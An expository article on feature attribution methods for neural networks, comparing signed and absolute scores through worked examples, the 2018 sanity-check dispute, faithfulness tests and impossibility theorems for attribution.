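# Sign and magnitude in feature attribution for neural networks

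## What an attribution score measures

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Given a trained network and one input, these methods score each piece of the input, called a feature, for its part in one output. Features are usually pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or entries such as age and blood pressure in a medical record. Some methods keep the sign of each score, so a heatmap can show features that push the output up in red and features that push it down in blue. Other methods keep only the magnitude. Whether to keep the sign depends on what the score measures, and the methods in common use measure at least two different things.

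### The target output

For attribution, a network is a function $f$ that turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ into one or more outputs. A model that predicts house prices has a single output, the price. A classifier has one output for each class, and the user must choose which one to explain. The chosen output is called the target output, and every score in the explanation refers only to it.

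Classifiers offer a further choice. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the target output be either the logit or the probability. The two are not interchangeable, because a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability if it raises the rival logits more. Attribution sizes are also not comparable between models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) has every method explain the same number within a model and compares only rankings within that model,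 because a linear classifier's output and a neural network's logit are on different scales.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest score is sensitivity, the rate at which the target output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. This is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, and the partial derivatives for all the features form the gradient.

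$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A sensitivity of −2 means that a small increase in the feature lowers the output by about twice that amount. Sensitivity is measured in output per unit of feature, such as dollars per square metre for floor area in a price model, so its size depends on the feature's unit. Recording the same floor area in square feet makes the sensitivity about eleven times smaller without changing the predictions. *NeuralSens* (2020), which describes tools for sensitivity analysis, recommends normalising the inputs for this reason.

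*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to explain image classifiers. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) later pointed out that a car detector's gradient explains what would make the picture more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car now.

A contribution is a score that credits a feature's actual value with a share of the target output. To assign that credit, the researcher must compare the value with the feature's absence. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the researcher picks a stand-in for absence, called the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for vision models and, for text models, a zero vector in place of the numbers that represent each word.

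*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives a feature's contribution in a linear model as the sensitivity multiplied by the feature's distance from its baseline value. The sensitivity is the same for every input, while the contribution varies with the feature's value. In a neural network the sensitivity also changes from input to input, and the standard methods differ in how they extend the product to account for this.

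Gradient × input takes the slope at the input itself and multiplies it by the feature's value, which amounts to a baseline of zero:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input, then multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

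Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The method adds feature $i$ to every possible subset $S$ of the other features and takes a weighted average of the changes in output. In $x_S$ the features outside $S$ hold their baseline values:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at 15 to 20 features. Beyond that, researchers rely on approximations, and SHAP is the best-known family of these.

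Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output value and passes it back through the network. Each neuron $k$ divides its share $R_k$ among the neurons $j$ that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied, $z_{jk}$ (in the simplest rule, the activation of $j$ times the connecting weight):

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

DeepLIFT, a close relative, does the same with differences from the values that the neurons take at the baseline.

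Some of these methods give identical scores on certain networks, despite their different formulas. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a common form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. On a linear model with a zero baseline, all the methods they studied give the same scores. They call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, which can mislead readers because most of the field uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction.

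The methods can give different scores when the model is nonlinear. Suppose $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The curve is flat at 2, so the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. Wang and colleagues describe this flattening, known as saturation, as one reason researchers introduced baselines.

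### Completeness

In that small example integrated gradients recovered exactly the rise in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call the general property completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^N R_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is also called conservation, efficiency or summation-to-delta. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have it by construction. LRP scores add up to $f(x)$ when the network has no bias terms (constants added inside the neurons), while gradient × input scores may not add up to the total, as happened above.

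Completeness lets a reader interpret a single score literally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) bases the meaning of both sign and magnitude on it, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) likewise interprets each score as a portion of the change in the function's value. If a price model's scores sum to the difference in price, a score of +3,000 on floor area attributes $3,000 of that difference to floor area.

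Requiring the scores to sum correctly is a weak constraint. Wang and colleagues note that it gives only one equation, with an unknown for each feature, so infinitely many lists of scores satisfy it. Letzgus and colleagues add that anyone can rescale arbitrary scores until they sum correctly, without making them any truer. Further axioms rule out more methods, and some sets of axioms leave only integrated gradients. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof of this uniqueness fixes in advance the class of methods and the path from baseline to input.

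### One prediction, two signs

The phrase "the sign of a feature" is incomplete because a feature's gradient and its contribution to the output can have opposite signs. For example, the linear function $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has gradient $(3, -2)$. At the input $(1, -1.5)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the contributions are $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $-2 \times -1.5 = 3$, so $x_2$ has a negative gradient but a positive contribution. The contributions sum to the output, 6, as completeness requires.

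The second feature therefore has a negative sensitivity and a positive contribution. Both are correct, because raising $x_2$ a little would lower the output, but the actual value of $x_2$ raises the output by 3 compared with a value of zero. All four contribution methods give $(3, 3)$ here, so approximation error does not explain the difference in sign. The sign of the contribution also depends on the baseline, unlike the gradient of a linear model. With a baseline of $(0, -2)$, where the output is 4, the contributions become 3 and −1, which sum to the new output difference of 2.

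Sensitivity and contribution can give features opposite rankings as well as opposite signs. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for two investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. The second investment has about ten times the sensitivity of the first, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it there. But the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, and the second only 10,000.

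The two kinds of score also differ in large networks. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranks internal features of a vision model both ways. One feature ranks second when the score accounts for how strongly it is active, but 146th by sensitivity alone. *Beyond Attention* (2026) studies a network that distinguishes people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by their gut bacteria. It reports both integrated gradients and the path-averaged gradient, which omits the factor for distance from the baseline. The path-averaged gradient can highlight species to which the model is highly sensitive even though their abundance in the sample is close to the baseline.

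### Four ways to report a score

After a method has computed sensitivities or contributions, its user must still decide how to present them. For example, the linear function $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has an output of 1 at the input $(1, 1)$, and with a zero baseline the contributions are 3 and −2.

| Report | Scores | Order | Unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3, −2 | Kept, by direction and by size | Kept | 1, the change in output |
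| Absolute value | 3, 2 | Kept by size only | Kept | 5, more than the change |
| Square | 9, 4 | Kept by size only | Squared | 13 |
| Positive part | 3, 0 | Kept among positive scores only | Kept | 3, the upward pushes alone |

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced absolute values to image explanation by giving each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels. Squared gradients come from an older tradition of sensitivity analysis in fields such as medical diagnosis and ecology. They sum to the squared length of the gradient (13 in the example, where gradient and contributions happen to be equal), but *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) notes that this sum has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a class. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, sets the negative values in its map to zero.

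If attribution scores keep their sign, we can test whether they give the correct direction of a feature's effect. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) does this for regression by revealing features to the model step by step. Revealing positively scored features first should raise the output, and revealing negatively scored features first should lower it. Absolute values and squares can't be tested this way because they discard the sign.

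The stage at which the sign is discarded also matters. If a feature's slope is +1 on half of a path and −1 on the other half, the average is 0, and taking its absolute value still gives 0, whereas averaging the absolute slopes gives 1. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares two versions of one path method, one of which discards the sign of the gradient at every step. The version that keeps the sign, which lets positive and negative gradients cancel, produced maps that overlapped better with the object in the picture on every network in the comparison. The version that discards the sign was more stable throughout, by up to two orders of magnitude.

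Averages over many inputs raise the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports each feature's mean signed score over 2,000 examples, along with the fraction of examples that share the majority sign, to check how well the mean represents individual cases.

### Why methods disagree

Different attribution methods often rank different features highest for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different effects. They first reproduced it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. The methods ranked features differently, but each feature's scores correlated strongly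 across people for all methods except plain gradients.

They then trained a network on artificial data with a known rule:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

The average of $X_2$ is 2. Plain gradients gave $X_2$ a score near 1 in every case, because one more unit of $X_2$ always adds about one unit to the output. Its gradient × input scores centred on 2, and its integrated gradients scores centred on 0 when the baseline was the average of each feature. For a case with $X_2 = 1$, a perfect model would therefore give a sensitivity of +1, a contribution of +1 relative to zero and a contribution of −1 relative to the average.

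Larger simulations, with twelve features and 200 repetitions, measured how closely each method's scores followed the true effects. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with average baselines did well, as did the Shapley-based methods. Plain gradients did about as well as guessing on continuous features. But for linear effects and categorical features, the absolute size of their scores almost perfectly separated ten features that mattered from ten that did not, so a method can detect relevant features even if it measures their contributions poorly.

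Koenen and Wright conclude that differing baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. But some of it is ordinary error, since gradient × input and LRP did much worse than other methods on nonlinear effects in their results. Their data were also simple, with uncorrelated features and additive effects, and so no interactions (effects that features have only jointly). They tested only regression, but consider this limit negligible because most methods explain a classifier's logits rather than its probabilities.

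Their evidence about the sign is weaker than it first appears, because they measure agreement by correlation, which ignores any constant shift. For example, if one method credits $X_2$ with its value and another credits it with its value minus 2, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly but have opposite signs whenever $X_2$ is between 0 and 2.

Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about how to treat the sign. Some keep it because it distinguishes features that raise an output from those that lower it. Others report only the magnitude because they want to know which features the network depends on, regardless of direction. Still others interpret the sign only relative to a specified alternative, such as a rival class, because a feature that moves a classifier towards one class moves it away from another.

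## The case for keeping the sign

Researchers who keep the sign point out that most predictions weigh evidence for and against an outcome, and that only signed scores distinguish the two. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the invented review "superb acting, dull plot". The target output is the logit for a positive review, which is 0.2 for a blank text (the baseline) and 0.7 for this one. The contributions are +2.0 for "superb", +0.3 for "acting", −1.6 for "dull" and −0.2 for "plot". The signed scores show strong evidence in both directions and a narrowly positive result. The absolute values show that "superb" and "dull" are important, but not which of them supports the prediction. A reader could guess that here from the meaning of the words, but usually couldn't with pixels or blood tests.

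Completeness also lets a reader check signed scores, but not absolute values, against the model's output. The four contributions sum to 0.5, and running the model on the blank text and on the review confirms that the logit rises by 0.5. This check is useful because software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a finite number of steps. A wrong sum shows that the steps are too coarse, although a correct sum proves little by itself. A reader can also add signed scores within a group, so the phrase "dull plot" gets −1.8.

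### Negative evidence in trained networks

This argument matters only if trained networks treat parts of an input as evidence against the target output. Ancona and colleagues thought this possibility important enough to base their choice of methods on it. They left out the absolute gradients of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman because taking the absolute value prevents a method from detecting positive and negative evidence, though they considered absolute gradients useful for finding the pixels where the smallest change moves the output most. They also left out Deep Taylor Decomposition, which assumes the input contains no negative evidence and so produces only positive scores.

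Their test extends the idea of completeness from the whole input to parts of it. It asks whether the scores of any $n$ features sum to the drop in output when those features go to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0}), \qquad |S| = n$$

They call this property Sensitivity-n, although it concerns what this report calls contributions. They proved that none of their methods can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture the joint effects of features. So they measured how closely each method came to satisfying it. For each input, they drew 100 random subsets of each size, from single features up to about 80 per cent of the input, and correlated the summed scores with the actual change in output. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs from each dataset, using classifiers of digits, photographs and film reviews.

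The correlation was close to one for at least some subset sizes. Since all the methods produce signed scores, Ancona and colleagues concluded that inputs can contain negative evidence and that these methods can report it correctly. High correlation alone does not establish this, because positive scores of different sizes could also track the output well. A test on a digit classifier gave more direct evidence. The researchers blacked out pixels one at a time in order of their scores, and removing the pixels with negative scores raised the target output, as it should if those pixels were lowering it.

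The results were worse on Inception V3, a much larger network for classifying photographs. All the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly there, and their heatmaps were full of fine-grained noise. A network can therefore use negative evidence even when the minus sign on any particular pixel is unreliable.

### The sanity-check dispute

In 2018, a dispute about whether explanations depend on the model at all turned out to be partly about the sign of the attributions. Julius Adebayo and three colleagues had presented a simple test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They generated an explanation of a trained network's output for an image, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and generated an explanation for the same image again. If the explanation reflects what the network has learned, it should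 change a great deal.

They randomised the network layer by layer, from the output to the input. At each stage they took the absolute values of the new and original scores and compared them using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the pixels in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For integrated gradients, on a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the correlation stayed near 1.0. On this evidence, a fully randomised network produced almost the same explanation as a trained one.

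Two of the inventors of integrated gradients defended it. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, repeated the randomisation on 50 random MNIST images and traced the high correlation to two choices in the analysis, the absolute values and the inclusion of black pixels. They measured the correlation in three ways:

| Scores compared | Pixels included | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
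| Absolute values | All | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values | Non-zero only | About 0.42 |
| Signed | All | 0.0 |

Integrated gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value, whether the network is trained or random. Here the baseline is black, so every black pixel scores zero. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, the black pixels tie for last place for both the trained and the random network, so the two rankings match on most of the image regardless of what either network computes.

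A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose a share $q$ of the pixels scores zero in both lists, while the other scores are positive and unrelated. The expected rank correlation is then approximately

$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were zero. Signed scores largely avoid the problem because the zeros fall in the middle of the order, between the negative and positive scores, where they add little to the correlation.

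Dropping the black pixels still left a correlation of about 0.4. Each remaining pixel's score is its brightness multiplied by an average slope. Randomising the weights makes the slope random but leaves the brightness unchanged, so the absolute scores before and after still tend to agree. Suppose one pixel has brightness 1.0 and another 0.2, with random slopes whose sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The brighter pixel gets the larger absolute score nine times out of ten, whatever the network has learned. To check whether this accounts for the remaining correlation, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied real images by random vectors and compared the absolute results. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437. When signs are kept, a random slope is as likely to put the brighter pixel at the bottom of the order as at the top, so the shared brightness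 no longer produces agreement.

Taking the absolute value contributed more to the correlation than including the black pixels did. Keeping the sign brought the correlation to zero even with every black pixel included, but removing the black pixels while still taking absolute values did not.

Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate channels. As the network became random, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's scores had covered whole strokes of the digit, while the random networks' scores looked disjointed. The sum of the scores also approached zero because, by completeness, it follows the logit for the original label, which collapsed. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, and they discussed only integrated gradients on MNIST.

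The later conference paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported correlations both with and without absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues extended the test to more methods and to larger images, including photographs classified by Inception v3, whose layers they randomised in 17 stages. With absolute values, integrated gradients and gradient × input still gave rankings similar to the originals. Without them, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Few pixels in a photograph sit exactly at the baseline, so zeros can hardly explain the remaining similarity there. Adebayo and colleagues attribute it to the input, which dominates when a method multiplies it by a gradient. Sundararajan and Taly had found the same mechanism behind their 0.42.

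The two groups therefore agree on what happens to the signed scores but differ on how much it matters to a person looking at a map. Adebayo and colleagues found that the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation. They rescaled every map before displaying it, which hides the sum of the scores, but argue that viewers would not perceive the sum anyway. Sundararajan and Taly accept part of this, since they call for more work on how people read attribution maps. Signed scores contain information about the model that absolute values remove, but a viewer may not notice it in a heatmap.

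A second experiment in the conference paper had a similar outcome. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their explanations with those from networks trained on the correct labels. The integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit stayed clearly visible.

Passing either test is weak evidence that a method's signs are correct. A correlation of zero shows that the scores depend on the weights, but incorrect signs can depend on the weights too. A method can also discard signs and still pass. Grad-CAM passed, although it sets the negative values in its final map to zero. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed, and its maps hardly changed at any stage.

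Even that failure may owe something to the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains one object and that the object determines the label. A random network may respond to the digit simply because nothing else is there, so a correct map for the trained network would resemble the map for the random one. They describe the task as a confounder, since it determines both the trained model and the images used to test it. Their remedy is to average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

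$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map highlighted the relevant one. With these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and did not compare signed with absolute scores, so their results do not change the findings about integrated gradients. The results do weaken guided backpropagation's earlier failure as evidence against discarding negative gradients.

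### Signed and absolute scores in language models

The randomisation tests show only whether scores depend on the model. A stricter test is whether the features with the highest scores matter to the prediction. One way to check is to hide them and see whether the model gets worse, but a model trained only on complete text may get worse simply because text is missing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar addressed this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024) by training the model on incomplete text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and hid between 0 and 100 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in half of each training batch. This did not reduce its performance on complete text.

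Madsen and colleagues then ranked the tokens in a text by one of several importance measures, hid the top-scoring ones, recomputed the scores and repeated this until every token was hidden. A measure is faithful if the model's performance falls faster than it does when tokens are hidden at random. The area between the two performance curves measures the difference, so a larger value is better and a negative value is worse than chance. The table shows their results for signed and absolute versions of three measures on SST2, which contains film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and bAbI-2, which contains synthetic questions about short stories. Leave-one-out hides one token at a time and records the change in the model's output.

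| Measure | SST2, signed | SST2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |

Keeping the sign helps leave-one-out and integrated gradients a lot, especially on sentiment, where signed scores have two to three times the area of absolute scores. The review "superb acting, dull plot" shows why. Hiding words in order of signed score removes "superb" first and leaves "dull" in place, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. Absolute scores put both words early in the order, and hiding "dull" pushes the classifier back towards the right answer.

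This also makes the comparison a little unfair. A ranking scores well on the test if it damages performance, and a signed ranking can do that by steering the model to the opposite label, whereas an absolute ranking doesn't show which tokens to leave in place. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and let readers decide whether the comparison is fair. The comparison shows that signs can be accurate enough to be useful, but not that absolute scores are worse at finding which tokens matter in either direction.

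Gradient × input gives the opposite result. On SST2, its signed version did worse than hiding tokens at random, while its absolute version did better. The absolute version also beat the signed one on bAbI-2, although the confidence intervals just overlap. This is probably because a slope measured at a single point often has the wrong sign for the effect of removing a whole word. If an important supporting token gets a large negative score by mistake, the signed ranking puts it last, but the absolute ranking still puts it near the top. Taking the absolute value can therefore reduce the effect of sign errors. This explanation fits the poor signs that Ancona and colleagues found on Inception V3.

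### Does a positive score mean that more is better?

The main objection to keeping the sign is that readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. If income has a positive contribution in a loan model, an applicant will naturally assume that earning more would raise the chance of approval. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is not valid in general.

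The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a model predicts the extra yield of a field from its dose of fertiliser. The prediction is 0 with no fertiliser, rises in a straight line to 2 at half a dose, and falls in a straight line to 1 at a full dose. With a baseline of no fertiliser, completeness requires the contribution of a full dose to be +1. But the slope at a full dose is −2, so adding more lowers the prediction. In a second model, the prediction rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the contribution is also +1, but adding more raises the prediction. A reader therefore can't infer from the contribution alone which way the output will move.

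The theorem extends this to inputs of any size. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, which here means that when a model is a plain sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. Fix an input, a feature and a small interval around that feature's value, then choose any two ways in which the output might behave within the interval, such as rising and falling. The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide which of the two behaviours the model has. Write TPR for the user's lowest probability of being right across all models with one behaviour, and TNR for the lowest probability across all models with the other. Then for every decision rule

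$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its value, and the baseline must put some weight on values outside the small interval. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not. Much as in the fertiliser example, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the input and any score, and construct a model that has both by adjusting its output far from the input to produce the required score.

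This is a worst-case statement, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To show that the problem also arises on average, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the one-feature models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the contribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time, provided that the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1. This holds for $n = 2$ and a baseline distribution centred on zero, where the rate is 29 to 31 per cent. But the condition also allows baselines close to the input, where the rate is much lower. For $n = 2$, a single baseline at 0.9 meets the condition, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The contribution is then $0.19a - 0.1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ only when $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.526, which happens in about one draw in a hundred.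 The mistake is to read a comparison with a distant baseline as a fact about how the model behaves near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on trained networks are harder to dismiss. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved single features up and down by up to 10 per cent of their range to see which direction raised the output, then tried to predict that direction from the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, including plain gradients, so completeness can't be the only cause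 of the failures.

The objection does not support using absolute values either. The theorem covers any decision rule, including one that uses only the size of the score. Bilodeau and colleagues also used absolute scores to test whether the output is unusually responsive to a feature, a question that does not require a sign. SHAP and integrated gradients again mostly performed near chance.

Defenders of signed contributions can reply that the theorem tests these scores as measures of sensitivity, which they were never meant to be. Ancona and colleagues had distinguished measuring contribution from measuring sensitivity five years earlier. On this view, the +1 for a full dose of fertiliser is correct because the field yields more with it than without it, and the mistake is to treat the score as advice to add more.

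The reply defends the definition of the scores, but it doesn't justify many of the ways people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit to patients, though a score near zero does not establish that. Defenders therefore have to give up the most natural reading of a plus sign and keep only the comparison with the baseline.

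Someone who needs the direction of change can measure it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, within a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient separates without error the features that affect the output from those that don't. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives.

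In *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*, Atkey and Perera (2025) propose computing the sign of a gradient without computing its size. Software normally obtains a gradient by multiplying and adding numerical slopes as it works through a program. Their method replaces the numbers with four symbols, +, −, 0 and ?. A plus times a minus gives a minus, but a plus added to a minus gives ?, because the result depends on sizes that the method does not track.

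They demonstrate it on a small image filter that scores a three-by-three grid of numbers:

$$\text{score} = x_5 - (x_1 + x_3 + x_7 + x_9) + x_4x_6 - x_5x_2$$

The cells are numbered row by row, and the rows contain (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 4) and (1, 7, 1). The signs come out as

$$\begin{pmatrix} - & - & - \\ + & ? & + \\ - & 0 & - \end{pmatrix}$$

The centre cell is marked ? because $x_5$ raises the score through the first term and lowers it through the last. The ordinary gradient is $1 - x_2 = -1$, but it would be positive if $x_2$ were 0.5. The definite signs are more robust because they hold for any change in the sizes of the inputs that keeps the inputs' signs the same.

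This offers a guarantee about direction that a contribution cannot, but it doesn't measure how much each cell matters. Atkey and Perera apply it to a hand-written formula, not a trained network. In a deep network, almost every input reaches the output along many paths, some with positive weights and some with negative, so most of the entries would probably be question marks.

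## The case for using only the magnitude

Someone who wants to know which inputs a model depends on may not need to know whether each input raises or lowers the output. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a loan model uses applicants' postcodes. The postcode raises the loan score by 2 points for half the applicants and lowers it by 2 points for the other half. The signed contributions average to 0, which would make the postcode look unused, so the auditor needs the average absolute contribution, which is 2 points.

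Some researchers go further and argue that the sign can mislead even in a single explanation, because it may reflect a property of the image unrelated to the class.

### Dark balls and white balls

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the sign's usefulness depended on the dataset. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient on a pixel means that brightening that pixel would support the class. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer attribution maps by taking the absolute value of the gradient. They suggest this may be because an object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings and still be the same object. The gradient for a ball would be negative if the ball were dark on a bright background and positive if it were white on a dark one.

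Suppose a toy classifier recognises a ball purely by its contrast with the ground, so that its output is $f = |b - g|$, where $b$ is the brightness of the ball and $g$ is the brightness of the ground.

| Picture | $b$ | $g$ | Output | Gradient for ball | Gradient for ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ball, bright ground | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1 | +1 |
| White ball, dark ground | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1 | −1 |

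The classifier relies on the ball equally in the two pictures, and the absolute gradient is 1 in both. The signs are also correct, because brightening a dark ball reduces the contrast. But a reader who sees the dark ball coloured blue will probably conclude that the ball counts against the class "ball".

The dark ball still gets a negative score when we measure contribution instead of sensitivity. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the ball −0.2 and the bright ground +0.9, which sum to the output of 0.7 as completeness requires. The ball's score is negative because a black ball would stand out even more. Taking the absolute value corrects the colour on the map but leaves the ball with a much smaller score than the ground. A completely black ball would score zero with or without the absolute value, a difficulty that Smilkov and colleagues raise about any method that multiplies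 by pixel values.

Their evidence for using absolute values on ImageNet is that the maps look clearer. They had no ground truth to compare the maps with, and a clearer map does not necessarily describe the network more accurately.

### Taking the absolute value before or after averaging

A single gradient is often unreliable. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a tiny distance, too small for a person to notice, and the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated sharply along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the signed gradients of $n$ noisy copies of the image, so that fluctuations in opposite directions cancel. An alternative is to take the absolute value of each gradient and then average:

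$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \epsilon_k) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|g_i(x + \epsilon_k)\big|$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. As with slopes along a path, taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't recover gradients that have cancelled. The signed average measures the direction that persists under small changes to the image, while the average of the absolute values measures how strongly the output responds in either direction.

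Magnitude has a further advantage when attributions are averaged over a whole dataset, because signed contributions can cancel. In a linear model with the average input as the baseline, each feature's signed contributions average to exactly zero over the dataset. Floor area could determine nearly all of a house's predicted price and still have a mean signed contribution of zero, because the positive contributions for large houses cancel the negative ones for small houses. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this.

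Squares show how much of the magnitude comes from a consistent direction:

$$\text{mean}(R_i^2) = \big(\text{mean}(R_i)\big)^2 + \text{variance}(R_i)$$

If one feature scores +1 for everybody and another scores +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half, both have a mean square of 1. The first feature's mean square comes entirely from its average score, while the second's comes entirely from variation in its scores.

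A drawback of using only the magnitude is that averaging no longer removes random error. Suppose a feature has no effect, but its estimated scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Over 2,000 inputs, the signed average will usually be within about 0.04 of zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average absolute score will be about 0.8, and more inputs won't reduce it. A ranking by mean absolute score can therefore put an irrelevant feature with noisy scores above a feature with a small, real effect.

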